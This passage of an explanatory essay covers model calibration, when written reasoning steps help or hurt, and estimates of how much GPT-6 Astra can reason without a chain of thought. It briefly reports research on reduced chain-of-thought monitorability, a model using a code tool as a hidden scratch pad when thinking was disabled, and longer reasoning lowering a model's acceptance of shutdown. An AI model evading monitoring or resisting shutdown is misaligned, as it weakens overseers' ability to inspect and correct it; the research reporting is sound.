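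Rafe and Das found an even stronger effect from the names of the options. They swapped the names, attaching "yes" to the description of a no and "no" to the description of a yes. If Jev had followed the descriptions, it would have chosen the same one as before. It switched descriptions in about half the workflow questions, compared with 1.3% when they asked the same question again. Neutral names such as 0 and 1 almost removed the effect. In everyday use the name and the description agree, so this shortcut would go unnoticed until somebody wrote an unusual question.

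In the main tests by Sharma and colleagues, Jev was underconfident, whereas Deußer and colleagues had mostly found overconfidence. The difference probably comes from the test cases. Generated cases have clear rules and correct labels, so Jev was right more often than its confidence implied. In public datasets, a reasonable answer counts as an error if the label is wrong, which lowers measured accuracy but not confidence.

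Underconfidence can lead to worse decisions when software acts on a model's probabilities. Sharma and colleagues set the penalty for rating a ticket's priority too low at twice the penalty for rating it too high. Choosing the priority with the lowest expected penalty according to Jev's probabilities then resulted in about twice the penalty of accepting Jev's top answer.

Jev could also be too confident when evidence was missing. When the researchers deleted the line giving the customer's plan, two priority levels fitted equally well, so an ideal answer would have given each a probability of about 0.5. Jev gave one of them an average of 0.89.

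### Images

A newer version, Jev 1.14, also accepts images. On the 42 datasets in *OmniDecisionBench* that require a choice, a yes/no answer or a grade, it averaged 80.1% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.045. It did best on reading documents and charts. On one set of abstract visual puzzles, all five models tested scored close to chance.

The benchmark also varied the format of each question without changing its content. When the answer options were put in an image and the question stayed as text, the error rate among the more confident half of Jev's answers rose from 3.2% to 8.8%. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy stayed almost at zero, so someone monitoring only that average would have missed that Jev's confidence had become a much worse guide to which answers were wrong.

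### Confidence in general language models

Developers can also get fast decisions from general language models. OpenAI released its Decisions API in beta on October 6, 2026 and made it generally available on October 22, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The API runs on GPT-6 Luna, a reasoning model that can also write text, and accepts up to 400 questions per request. OpenAI advertises it as ten times faster than its standard text interface, but the changelog gives no accuracy or calibration figures.

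A developer can estimate a general model's confidence by reading the probabilities it assigns to the answer options, as Deußer and colleagues did with Qwen, or by asking it to state a percentage. Some models allow only the second method. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, doesn't return token probabilities, and users can't turn its reasoning off.

Pretrained models tend to be reasonably well calibrated, but later training on instructions and human preferences often makes their calibration worse. Deußer and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report and a study by Katherine Tian and colleagues as evidence. Tian's group also found that after this training, the confidence a model states in words can be better calibrated than its token probabilities.

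Rafe and Das found that asking for probabilities in words gave better calibration than reading the option probabilities in one newer model, but worse calibration in another. Gemma-4-31B gave its top option a probability of at least 0.999 in 78% of the workflow decisions, but it was right on only 74% of all the decisions. Its calibration error was 0.244 with option probabilities and 0.106 with probabilities in words. Qwen3.6-27B had errors of 0.061 with option probabilities and 0.126 with probabilities in words. Nobody can therefore assume that either method is better for a new model. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because it didn't include versions of these two models from before that training.

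Asking for a percentage can also lead a model to format its answer incorrectly. Qwen3.6-27B did this in 160 of 600 replies on the 150-option task, which cut its measured accuracy to 68.3%. Accepting those replies despite their format raised it to 90.7%.

A model can word the same answer to an open-ended question in many ways, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", which splits the answer's probability among them. Researchers can instead sample many answers, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. If 80 of 100 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.8. Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that models with only pretraining are well calibrated by this measure. They argue that this happens when a model can easily predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Instruction training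 with reinforcement learning broke this calibration.

### Does reasoning first improve calibration?

Nakkiran and colleagues also found that chain of thought damages calibration over meanings. Their theory predicts this, because a model may be unable to tell where its steps will lead before it has written them. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, however, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. They attribute the gain to the models trying alternatives and backtracking, which let them adjust their confidence along the way.

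These findings can both be true because the studies measured different things. Nakkiran and colleagues counted how often sampled answers agreed, while Yoon and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in words. The difference matters because a chain of thought can make a model's final answer look more certain than it is. The overall probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ is an average over all the chains $c$ that the model might have written:

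$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, c).$$

Suppose a model writes ten chains of reasoning about a support ticket, and seven end with billing and three with technical support. At the end of each chain, the model may give a probability of 0.99 to the answer it reached, even though it chooses billing only about 70% of the time. The 0.99 mostly measures whether the answer follows from the written steps, and it can be high even when those steps are wrong.

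Rafe and Das tested one model, Qwen3.6-27B, with and without reasoning. Each cell gives its accuracy, followed by its calibration error.

| Task | Option probabilities, no reasoning | Stated in words, no reasoning | Stated in words, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow decisions | 73.3%, 0.061 | 72.5%, 0.126 | 72.1%, 0.129 |
| Purpose of a request | 91.2%, 0.044 | 68.3%, 0.023 | 92.8%, 0.038 |
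| Purpose of a banking query | 80.0%, 0.101 | 76.5%, 0.106 | 82.5%, 0.113 |
| Emotion, with labels raters agreed on | 58.5%, 0.225 | 53.0%, 0.211 | 60.6%, 0.175 |

Comparing the last two columns is the fair test of reasoning, because both use confidence stated in words. Reasoning made calibration slightly worse on three tasks and better on the fourth. The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret, because part of the largest gain came from fewer badly formatted replies.

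On the workflow decisions, how the researchers obtained the confidence mattered more than whether the model had reasoned. With errors limited to 5%, Qwen could answer 42% of cases without reasoning when they used its option probabilities. When they used its stated probabilities, it could answer 4% without reasoning and 10% with it. Reasoning also cost about ten times as much as reading the option probabilities. These results cover only one model on short classification tasks that take little working out, so reasoning might improve calibration more on harder problems.

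### Correcting a model's confidence

A model's fast judgments are much easier to check than a human expert's. Anyone with labeled cases can run the model on thousands of them for a few dollars, compare its confidence with its accuracy, and adjust the probabilities to match. Human experts often can't tell when their intuition is reliable, and few make enough scored judgments for anyone else to find out.

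A common adjustment is *temperature scaling*, which divides every option's score by a number $T$ before applying the softmax. A $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident, and a $T$ below 1 makes it more confident. In the earlier routing example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 gave billing a probability of 0.84, which falls to 0.63 with $T = 2$. The tester chooses the $T$ that makes the probabilities best fit the labeled cases. Scaling doesn't change the top option, so it can't correct a wrong answer.

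When Rafe and Das fitted a separate temperature for each of four social-science tasks, including those on power and personal attacks, Jev's pooled calibration error fell from 0.251 to 0.038. But on most of these tasks, Jev's confidence still did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones, which temperature scaling can't fix.

A correction fitted on one kind of question can also make a model's confidence less accurate on another. On the 150-option task, the temperature built into Kev-9B, an open decision model, raised its calibration error from 0.051 to 0.377, probably because the developer had fitted it on questions with far fewer options. In *OmniDecisionBench*, temperature scaling also raised Jev's calibration error on image questions from 0.026 to 0.063, although another measure of its probabilities improved. Sharma and colleagues found that the same model can be overconfident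 on one question and underconfident on another, so applying a single correction to every question may make its confidence more accurate on some and less accurate on others.

A confidence threshold that limits errors on some datasets may not do so on others. *OmniDecisionBench* chose thresholds that allowed 5% errors on some datasets, then applied them to other datasets. In one test, Jev's overall error rate on accepted answers was 5.5%, close to the target. In a stricter one, it was 10.8%, even though Jev accepted only 18.5% of the cases. Error rates also varied by subject, from under 2% on charts and documents to between 10% and 12% on general knowledge and everyday images.

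The labeled sample also has to be large enough. With 500 cases and accuracy near 50%, the measured accuracy is uncertain by about 4.4 percentage points either way. Even a perfectly calibrated model will show some calibration error by chance. Sharma and colleagues estimate how much by simulating a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences, then compare the real model's error with that estimate.

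A company that has corrected its refund model on English tickets would therefore need new labeled cases before using the same threshold on Welsh ones. It would also need them after rewording the question, adding a category or changing the model. The default name "jev-latest" can start pointing to a new version without notice, so the company should specify the version it has tested.

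## Which problems need written steps?

A model needs written steps when its answer depends on a chain of intermediate results too long for one forward pass. Most such problems come from mathematics and logic, and written steps helped 2024 models little on other problems. Newer models can solve far more problems without them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves most problems in one competition mathematics set without writing out its work, but still fails some questions that a person who knows the facts could answer in under two minutes.

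### How writing a result down helps

Multiplying 47 by 83 on paper usually takes three lines:

- 47 × 80 = 3,760
- 47 × 3 = 141
- 3,760 + 141 = 3,901

The two products can be computed at the same time because neither depends on the other, but the addition can't start until both are done. A model that answers in one pass must fit this whole sequence into its layers. Suppose it has 60 layers and finishes both products at layer 40. That leaves 20 layers for the addition, and if carrying the digits takes 25, the answer will be wrong even though the method is sound.

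When a model writes "3,760", the number becomes input to its next pass, where all 60 layers can process it. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes the written steps as a scratch pad. The number also stays in the text, so the model can refer to it again ten lines later.

Each written step is also easier than the whole problem. A model has probably seen 47 × 3 in training far more often than 47 × 83. Writing the steps therefore replaces one judgment the model has rarely practiced with several it has practiced a lot.

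### A limit on what one pass can compute

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on what a transformer, the network design behind most language models, can compute in one pass. They showed that if the network has a fixed number of layers and its internal numbers gain precision only slowly as the input gets longer, a circuit of simple vote-counting gates can compute everything the transformer does, and the circuit's depth doesn't grow with the length of the input.

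Such circuits can multiply or sort long lists of numbers. But a widely held conjecture, unproved at the time, implies that they can't do some tasks in which each step acts on the result of the last. One example is tracking five cups in a row through a long series of swaps between pairs. If the conjecture is right, no transformer of fixed depth can work out in one pass where each cup ends up for series of every length.

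Written steps remove this limit. In a 2024 follow-up, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can solve problems like the cups if it can write a number of tokens proportional to the input's length. If the number of tokens can grow as some fixed power of that length, the transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of operations that also grows as some fixed power of the length.

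The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't settle whether a particular model can follow 12 swaps. It also concerns what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, which training may never find. Multiplication is one of the problems that a fixed stack of layers can solve without written steps. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* ("no-CoT" means without a chain of thought), both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a set of arithmetic questions with no written steps. The three lines for 47 × 83 make the problem easier, but a model that has learned a good enough method can skip them. No amount of learning would let a fixed stack of layers skip the steps for a long enough series of swaps.

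### The rule has to fit

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions are therefore not enough when the judge is a model. Even if the environment is regular and the model has had plenty of practice with good feedback, its fast answer will still fail if the rule takes more sequential work than the model can do before it answers. This is probably why Jev failed at FrozenLake, the game on slippery ice.

Suppose a customer paid $240 for 12 seats for a 30-day month and canceled five of them after ten days. A model can recognize from the wording of the support ticket that the customer wants money back. But no phrase in the ticket resembles the refund amount, so the model has to calculate it. Five seats at $20 each cost $100, and two-thirds of the month remains, so the refund is $66.67.

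Whether a problem needs written steps depends on how many of its steps have to wait for the result of another, not on the length of the input. To say whether any of 200 messages mentions a lawyer, a model can check them all in parallel and combine the results. A thread of ten messages can be harder if the customer adds two seats, removes one, switches plan and then asks to undo the last change, because each message applies to the order as the previous one left it.

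### Where steps helped in 2024

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied where a chain of thought improves on a direct answer. They searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that made the comparison, in 1,218 experiments. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. The models are long out of date, so these results are now a historical baseline.

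"To CoT or Not to CoT?" tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found that written steps helped mainly with math and symbolic reasoning. They raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 41.6 on MATH, a harder set. They made little or no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension, although people would say that such questions take reasoning.

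Sprague and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a problem maps naturally onto an agreed formal system, such as arithmetic or logic. "12 × 4" does, but a question about where on a river someone could hold a cup upright and catch water doesn't, and the model has to come up with a waterfall to answer it. Several apparent exceptions turned out to contain some hidden calculation. Written steps helped on one set of moral questions, for example, because each question requires verdicts on two separate stories and the model has to combine them.

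On MMLU, a large set of exam questions in many subjects, direct answers were almost as accurate as reasoned ones unless the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the total accuracy gain from reasoning. The sign is a good marker of calculation, but a developer can't rely on it to decide in advance which questions need steps, because it may appear only after the model has started writing them.

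Another experiment separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying out the plan. Written steps helped mostly with carrying it out, but a conventional solver program did that part better. To calculate the $66.67 refund, a company could therefore have the model extract the price, the number of seats and the dates, and leave the arithmetic to ordinary code. Sprague and colleagues also point out that a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for instance by asking for the direct answer under several prompts and combining the results.

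### Comparisons since reasoning models arrived

By 2025, asking a model to think step by step had become less useful. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested the request on difficult science questions. Models without built-in reasoning improved a little on average, but sometimes missed questions they had answered correctly without it. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took longer. They write a chain of thought whether or not anyone asks for one, so their results don't show whether the steps themselves help.

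A better test is to run the same model with and without reasoning. Rafe and Das did this with Qwen3.6-27B on short classification tasks. After they accounted for badly formatted replies, reasoning usually changed accuracy by no more than a few points. That fits the 2024 pattern, since sorting a banking query takes no calculation.

Turning off a model's thinking mode doesn't always stop it from reasoning in writing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost as well on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when testers disabled its thinking mode. But it could still run Python code, and it used the code tool as a scratch pad, writing long comments, printing something trivial and repeating the process. Anyone who wants to know what a model can do in a single pass has to check everything it writes, including what it sends to its tools.

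### When no step settles the question

Written steps are less dependable when the problem doesn't break down into parts that each have a definite answer. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested this with 40 published findings about the effects of policies. In one, daycare centers began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for instead of a breach of a moral obligation. The paper classed each finding as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive, according to what an informed layperson would expect. Four models answered a question about each finding ten times under each of five prompts, for 8,000 trials in total.

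In 26 of the cases, the models had to say whether the policy had increased something, decreased it or made no significant difference. Asking them to think step by step, rather than asking a plain question, raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on the obvious cases but by only 13.8 on the counter-intuitive ones, from 70% to 83.8%. He argues that the step-by-step reasoning starts from the same expectation that produces the wrong fast answer, and that later steps only partly overcome it.

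The errors were consistent, so taking the majority answer of ten attempts raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 71.9% across all the prompts. The models got the daycare case right only 39% of the time, although it comes from a famous experiment. In general, they did no better on heavily cited studies than on obscure ones. He concludes that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. However, a citation count is only a rough guide to how often a finding appears in training data.

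If a misleading expectation caused the errors, as He suggests, models answering the plain question should have done much worse on counter-intuitive cases than on obvious ones. But He's averages imply that they were also right only about 70% to 73% of the time on the obvious cases. Written steps then raised accuracy on those cases to nearly 100%, while something held it back on the counter-intuitive ones. There were only eight counter-intuitive cases of this type, so a few odd ones could explain the difference. Three people who checked the sorting also agreed only moderately about which findings were counter-intuitive.

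The model mattered at least as much as the prompt. On the eight counter-intuitive cases, GPT-5.2 averaged 94.5% across all prompts, and the older GPT-4.1 averaged 43.2%. Guessing would give 33%.

Even so, written steps probably help less with the daycare case than with multiplication. Each line of working for 47 × 83 has one right answer, which the model can produce reliably, and the last line follows from the others. A model that lists how a fine might affect parents will correctly write that fines deter people and that fines can replace guilt. But it still has to make a fast judgment about which effect is stronger, and the list doesn't make that judgment any easier. On some tasks, written steps even lower accuracy.

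### How to measure what a model can do without steps

Timing people on a problem is one way to estimate how hard it is for a model. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR recorded how long each task took people and then gave each model eight attempts at it. Models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer, and the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success between tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the human time at which a curve fitted to its results predicts a 50% success rate.

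*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* applies the idea to answers without written steps. Users can't switch Astra's reasoning off, so the testers set it to low effort, told the model to answer from recall and checked that it had used no reasoning tokens. The main estimate covers 31 sets of questions whose answers are a single token. The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}},$$

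where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $s$ sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. The success rate is corrected for lucky guesses. For Astra, one version of the fit gives $h$ = 18.7 minutes and $s$ = 0.554. On that curve, Astra solves 80% of the problems that take a person a minute and a half, half of those that take 18.7 minutes and about 34% of those that take an hour.

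Astra's horizon of about 19 minutes drops to about 1.3 minutes (95% interval 29 seconds to 4.5 minutes) if it needs to be right 80% of the time. A problem shorter than 19 minutes may therefore still need written steps.

The 18.7-minute figure also assumes that Astra would score zero on ten imaginary sets of problems, which would take a person between 2 and 96 hours. The testers added these sets because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets in the full collection, which left too few hard problems to show where it stops succeeding. Without the imaginary sets, the horizon was 2.5 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest problems. Adding them narrowed the interval to between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and the testers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. GPT-5.5's horizon was 3 minutes, though its interval ran from under a minute to 62 minutes.

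A reader objected that the upper limit comes largely from the zeros, since Astra might well solve half of any new problems in the two-to-four-hour range. The reader preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that any horizon it had would probably be above 8 minutes. The testers replied that Astra does badly on several sets of much shorter puzzles, so it would probably fail at longer versions of them. Their own checks support the reader's wording. When they varied the number of imaginary sets and the length of the problems in them, the lower end of the interval stayed between 6 and 11 minutes, but the upper end ranged from 28 minutes to 219 hours.

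The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a separate estimate, based on mathematics problems, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The best figure for the earlier models AISI tested was about 6 minutes. Both times estimate how hard the problems are for people, and Astra itself answers far faster.

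The two estimates are roughly consistent. On competition mathematics alone, the other testers estimated Astra's horizon at 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41. Together, the two estimates make it hard to dismiss the jump as a product of one set of questions, although AISI's covers only mathematics, which may suit Astra unusually well.

### What now fits into one pass

Separate results for each task are more useful than a single horizon for choosing between a fast answer and a reasoned one. These scores come from the same tests, in which GPT-5.5 and Astra answered without written steps.

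| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| School word problems (GSM1k) | 84% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

School word problems show how much the need for written steps has fallen. In 2024, written steps improved accuracy on these problems more than on any other task that Sprague and colleagues singled out. Astra now gets 97% right without written steps on GSM1k, which imitates the problem set used in that study.

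Horizons on Sudoku and KenKen have barely changed by comparison. In both puzzles, each number a solver fills in restricts the others, so the solution tends to be a long chain of deductions. Astra's horizon is only about 15 seconds on KenKen, but 2.6 hours on a task that involves spotting sabotage in a record of another AI agent's actions. An average over such different tasks is a poor estimate of the horizon on any one of them.

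Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, isolated the effect of chain length. He wrote 24 questions, most of which need several facts in sequence, and asked Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each question at least 20 times. He told the models to give the answer as their first token. Four of the questions share the same final steps, but each longer one adds steps at the start. To answer the shortest, a model has to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and give the chemical element with that atomic number. The longer ones describe Belgrade indirectly.

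| Where the question starts | Links in the chain | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 30% | 100% |
| The Danube, on which Belgrade is the capital farthest downstream | 4 | 0% | 70% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 5 | 4% | 62% |
| Albert Einstein, who was born in Ulm | 6 | 0% | 20% |

Einstein's birthplace, the last link, is well known, yet asking for it cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%. The length of the chain seems to be the problem, since Astra gets the rest of the question right more often than not. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five links when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. He wrote many of the questions himself, so Astra probably hadn't memorized the answers. With 20 to 50 attempts per question, the fall from 100% to 20% is too large to be chance, though the gap between 70% and 62% could be.

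A person who knew all these facts could answer any of the four questions in under two minutes. Astra fails at some questions that take a person two minutes but solves some mathematics problems that take 40, so the time a person needs is only a rough guide to the number of dependent steps. A competition problem may take a student 40 minutes because the right idea is hard to find, and a model that recognizes the idea at once may have only a few steps left.

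### Why more fits than before

Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps if they start from a pretrained model with lower *perplexity*, and that some architecture changes also help. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, on average, when it predicts each token of a text. At a perplexity of 2, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiled evidence of the same relationship and found a strong correlation.

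A likely reason is that people often write down results, such as 47 × 83 = 3,901, without showing how they got them. To predict the final number well, a model has to do the multiplication before it reaches that point. Pretraining therefore rewards calculation within a single pass wherever the working is missing, and a model that gets better at predicting text probably gets better at this too.

Subramani argues that something specific, beyond greater intelligence, must let the model look up more facts in sequence, and he suspects the architecture. According to press reports, Astra is a *looped transformer*, which runs its data through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. The block's output goes straight back in without passing through the scratch pad, according to Fortune.

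Looping could help with chains of facts in particular. Suppose a network looks up facts about cities in its tenth layer but doesn't identify the city as Belgrade until its thirtieth. An ordinary network has already passed the layer where it could have looked up the airport. A looped network goes through that layer again and carries back its whole internal state, which can hold much more than a single written token.

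Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, thinks looping is less of a departure than the reports suggest. Repeating layers adds computation before the next token, but so does adding new layers, and he thinks either would let a model write fewer intermediate steps. The extra depth also seems modest, since OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted by Sheffield and colleagues, said the company's frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4. Doubling the depth doesn't obviously explain Astra's results, unless looped layers help more than the same number of new ones, as Subramani suspects. Astra had better pretraining as well as the reported loop, so we can't tell from its scores alone how much each contributed.

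A model could also repeat a block of its layers a variable number of times, instead of writing more tokens as most reasoning models do. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built such a language model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, and its user chooses the number of repeats. Merrill and Sabharwal's limit assumes a fixed number of layers, so it wouldn't apply to a model that repeated the block more often on longer problems. With enough repeats, that model could track the cups through any number of swaps.

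Users rarely know a model's perplexity or number of layers, but they can still find out how long a chain it can handle. As Subramani did, they can take a question the model always gets right, add one dependent step at a time and note where its accuracy starts to fall. For the support thread, that means testing the model on orders that the customer changed once, twice and then five times.

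## When does reasoning make answers worse?

Reasoning can make an answer worse when the fast answer was already good and the written steps shift attention to something easier to put into words. Psychologists first reported this in people. In 2024, researchers found it in language models on three of six tasks adapted from those experiments, and GPT-4o's accuracy on one of them fell by 23 percentage points. Longer reasoning can also lead a model to give weight to irrelevant details, or hide how unsure the model was. Most of the largest drops were in models that are now out of date, and tests in 2026 found mixed effects.

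### Jam, college courses and a bank robber

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote down why they had chosen their major. The ratings of students who hadn't analyzed the jams correlated at 0.55 with trained tasters' rankings, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. For students who had analyzed them, the correlation was 0.11.

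A second study asked 243 students to choose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analyzing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, and that evaluating every attribute makes the options look more alike.

The jam study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so their memories may have blurred. Five people in an early version wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more with the experts, but five people are too few to settle the question. Experts also aren't the only standard in a matter of taste. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that attitudes formed after reflection might be better informed, though they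 think people often form satisfactory preferences without it.

There is stronger evidence that describing a face in words can make it harder to recognize. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a video of a simulated bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber in writing. Those people were 25 percentage points less likely than the others to pick him out of a lineup. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories and found a drop of only 4 points (95% interval 1 to 7). But their instructions had accidentally put a 20-minute crossword between the description and the lineup. When 22 of the laboratories moved the description to just before the lineup, the drop was 16 points (12 to 20), and all 22 found a drop.

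Describing the robber may have made people more cautious without damaging their memory. When they got the lineup wrong, they were more likely than people who hadn't described him to say he wasn't there rather than pick an innocent face. The robber was always in the lineup, so caution could only lower their scores. Alogna and colleagues recommend adding lineups without him to separate the effects of caution and memory damage.

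The well-known claim that people choose better after a distraction than after deliberating has also not held up. In an early study, 60% of people chose the best of several fictional cars after solving anagrams, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated from memory. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, looked for conditions that would reproduce this benefit and reported further failures to replicate it. A Dutch experiment with almost 400 participants found no advantage either.

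### The same tasks given to models

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted six tasks on which psychologists had reported that thinking made people perform worse. They expected written steps to worsen a model's answers only where the model shared the limitation that had affected people, so they predicted worse answers on the first three tasks in this table.

| Task | Proposed reason that thinking hurt people | Effect of written steps on a model |
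|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters fits a hidden grammar | The pattern is hard to describe | GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% |
| Matching a face | Descriptions list features and miss how they fit together | GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | Explanations favor simple rules | GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes through the list, up from 2.9 |
| Spotting a contradiction | Explaining how both statements could be true hides the conflict | GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset |
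| Judging when water in a tilted cup reaches the rim | Imagining the movement works better than words | No significant change in any model |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | The details overload memory | Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% on the easiest choices |

In the grammar task, a model saw 15 strings that followed hidden rules and judged whether a new one did too. On 440 problems, OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly. People often quote this 36.3-point gap as a drop, but it compares two different models. The largest drop from reasoning within one model was GPT-4o's 23.1 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't drop at all. On a smaller set of problems, GPT-4o scored 64.6% when it explored several lines of reasoning, barely above the 62.5% it got with an ordinary chain of thought.

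The labeling task shows most clearly how reasoning can mislead a model. Each list had ten vehicles, and the model learned after each guess whether the guess was right. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique color identified it exactly. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually labeled every vehicle correctly by the second or third pass, since the earlier answers were in the conversation. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it stopped improving at about eight out of ten, the score the 80% rule would give.

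Reasoning can do this kind of damage only if the model's direct answers are better than chance. On the contradiction task, most models' direct answers were close to chance, so reasoning could only help. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the best direct answers, and its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 68.2% with reasoning on the dataset where GPT-4o gained 40 points. The harm is therefore most likely where a model meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for good intuition. A developer can't predict it from the psychology alone and would also have to test the model's direct answers.

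We can learn little from the apartment task about how people and models differ. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can reread every detail, while people had to remember them. But the human result came from the same research on distraction that others couldn't reproduce, so there may have been no human effect for models to share.

The psychology experiments were still a good guide to where reasoning fails. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 comparisons collected by Sprague and colleagues, and found significantly more and larger drops in performance among their own. But Liu's team had to adapt the tasks for models, and they accept that other versions of the last three tasks might also have shown harm.

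### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reasoning model can reason for too long. In one setup, they told models how much to reason. In the other, they set no length, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length of reasoning. Longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic tests, so they designed tasks to expose failures.

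Some questions contained distractions, such as irrelevant probabilities added to a question about how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the distractions were snippets of code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The models tended to try to use everything in the question, and sometimes considered the simple answer before going back to the distraction.

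Other questions imitated famous puzzles. In one, there was a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of $n$ people shared a birthday, and the model had to say how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models mistook the question for the birthday paradox and began the complicated calculation that the paradox usually requires. Adding distractions made OpenAI's o3 more accurate, apparently because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognize.

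Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlated at 0.73 with the real grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which were plausible predictors but much less informative. Giving it the habits and grades of 8 or 16 other students largely corrected this.

On logic puzzles with many linked clues, models worked through the clues in order in their shortest answers, while in their longest they often tested every arrangement and questioned sound deductions. Longer answers were less accurate when models chose how long to reason, but results were mixed when researchers set the amount of reasoning.

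Longer reasoning also changed answers to some questions that have no agreed correct answer. When asked whether it minded being shut down, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% of the time with a lot. For o3, the rate rose slightly, from 72% to 76%.

Evidence that longer reasoning causes errors is stronger when researchers set the length than when the model chooses it. A model that is already confused may write more, so a link between long answers and wrong ones doesn't show that the length caused the errors. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractions, but only when it chose its own length. Opus 4's drop is more convincing because it also appeared when researchers set its reasoning budget. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones, but this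 doesn't show that length caused the errors either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) offers somewhat better evidence. Longer reasoning also went with failure on its questions about what other people believe or intend, and limiting the length reduced the failures.

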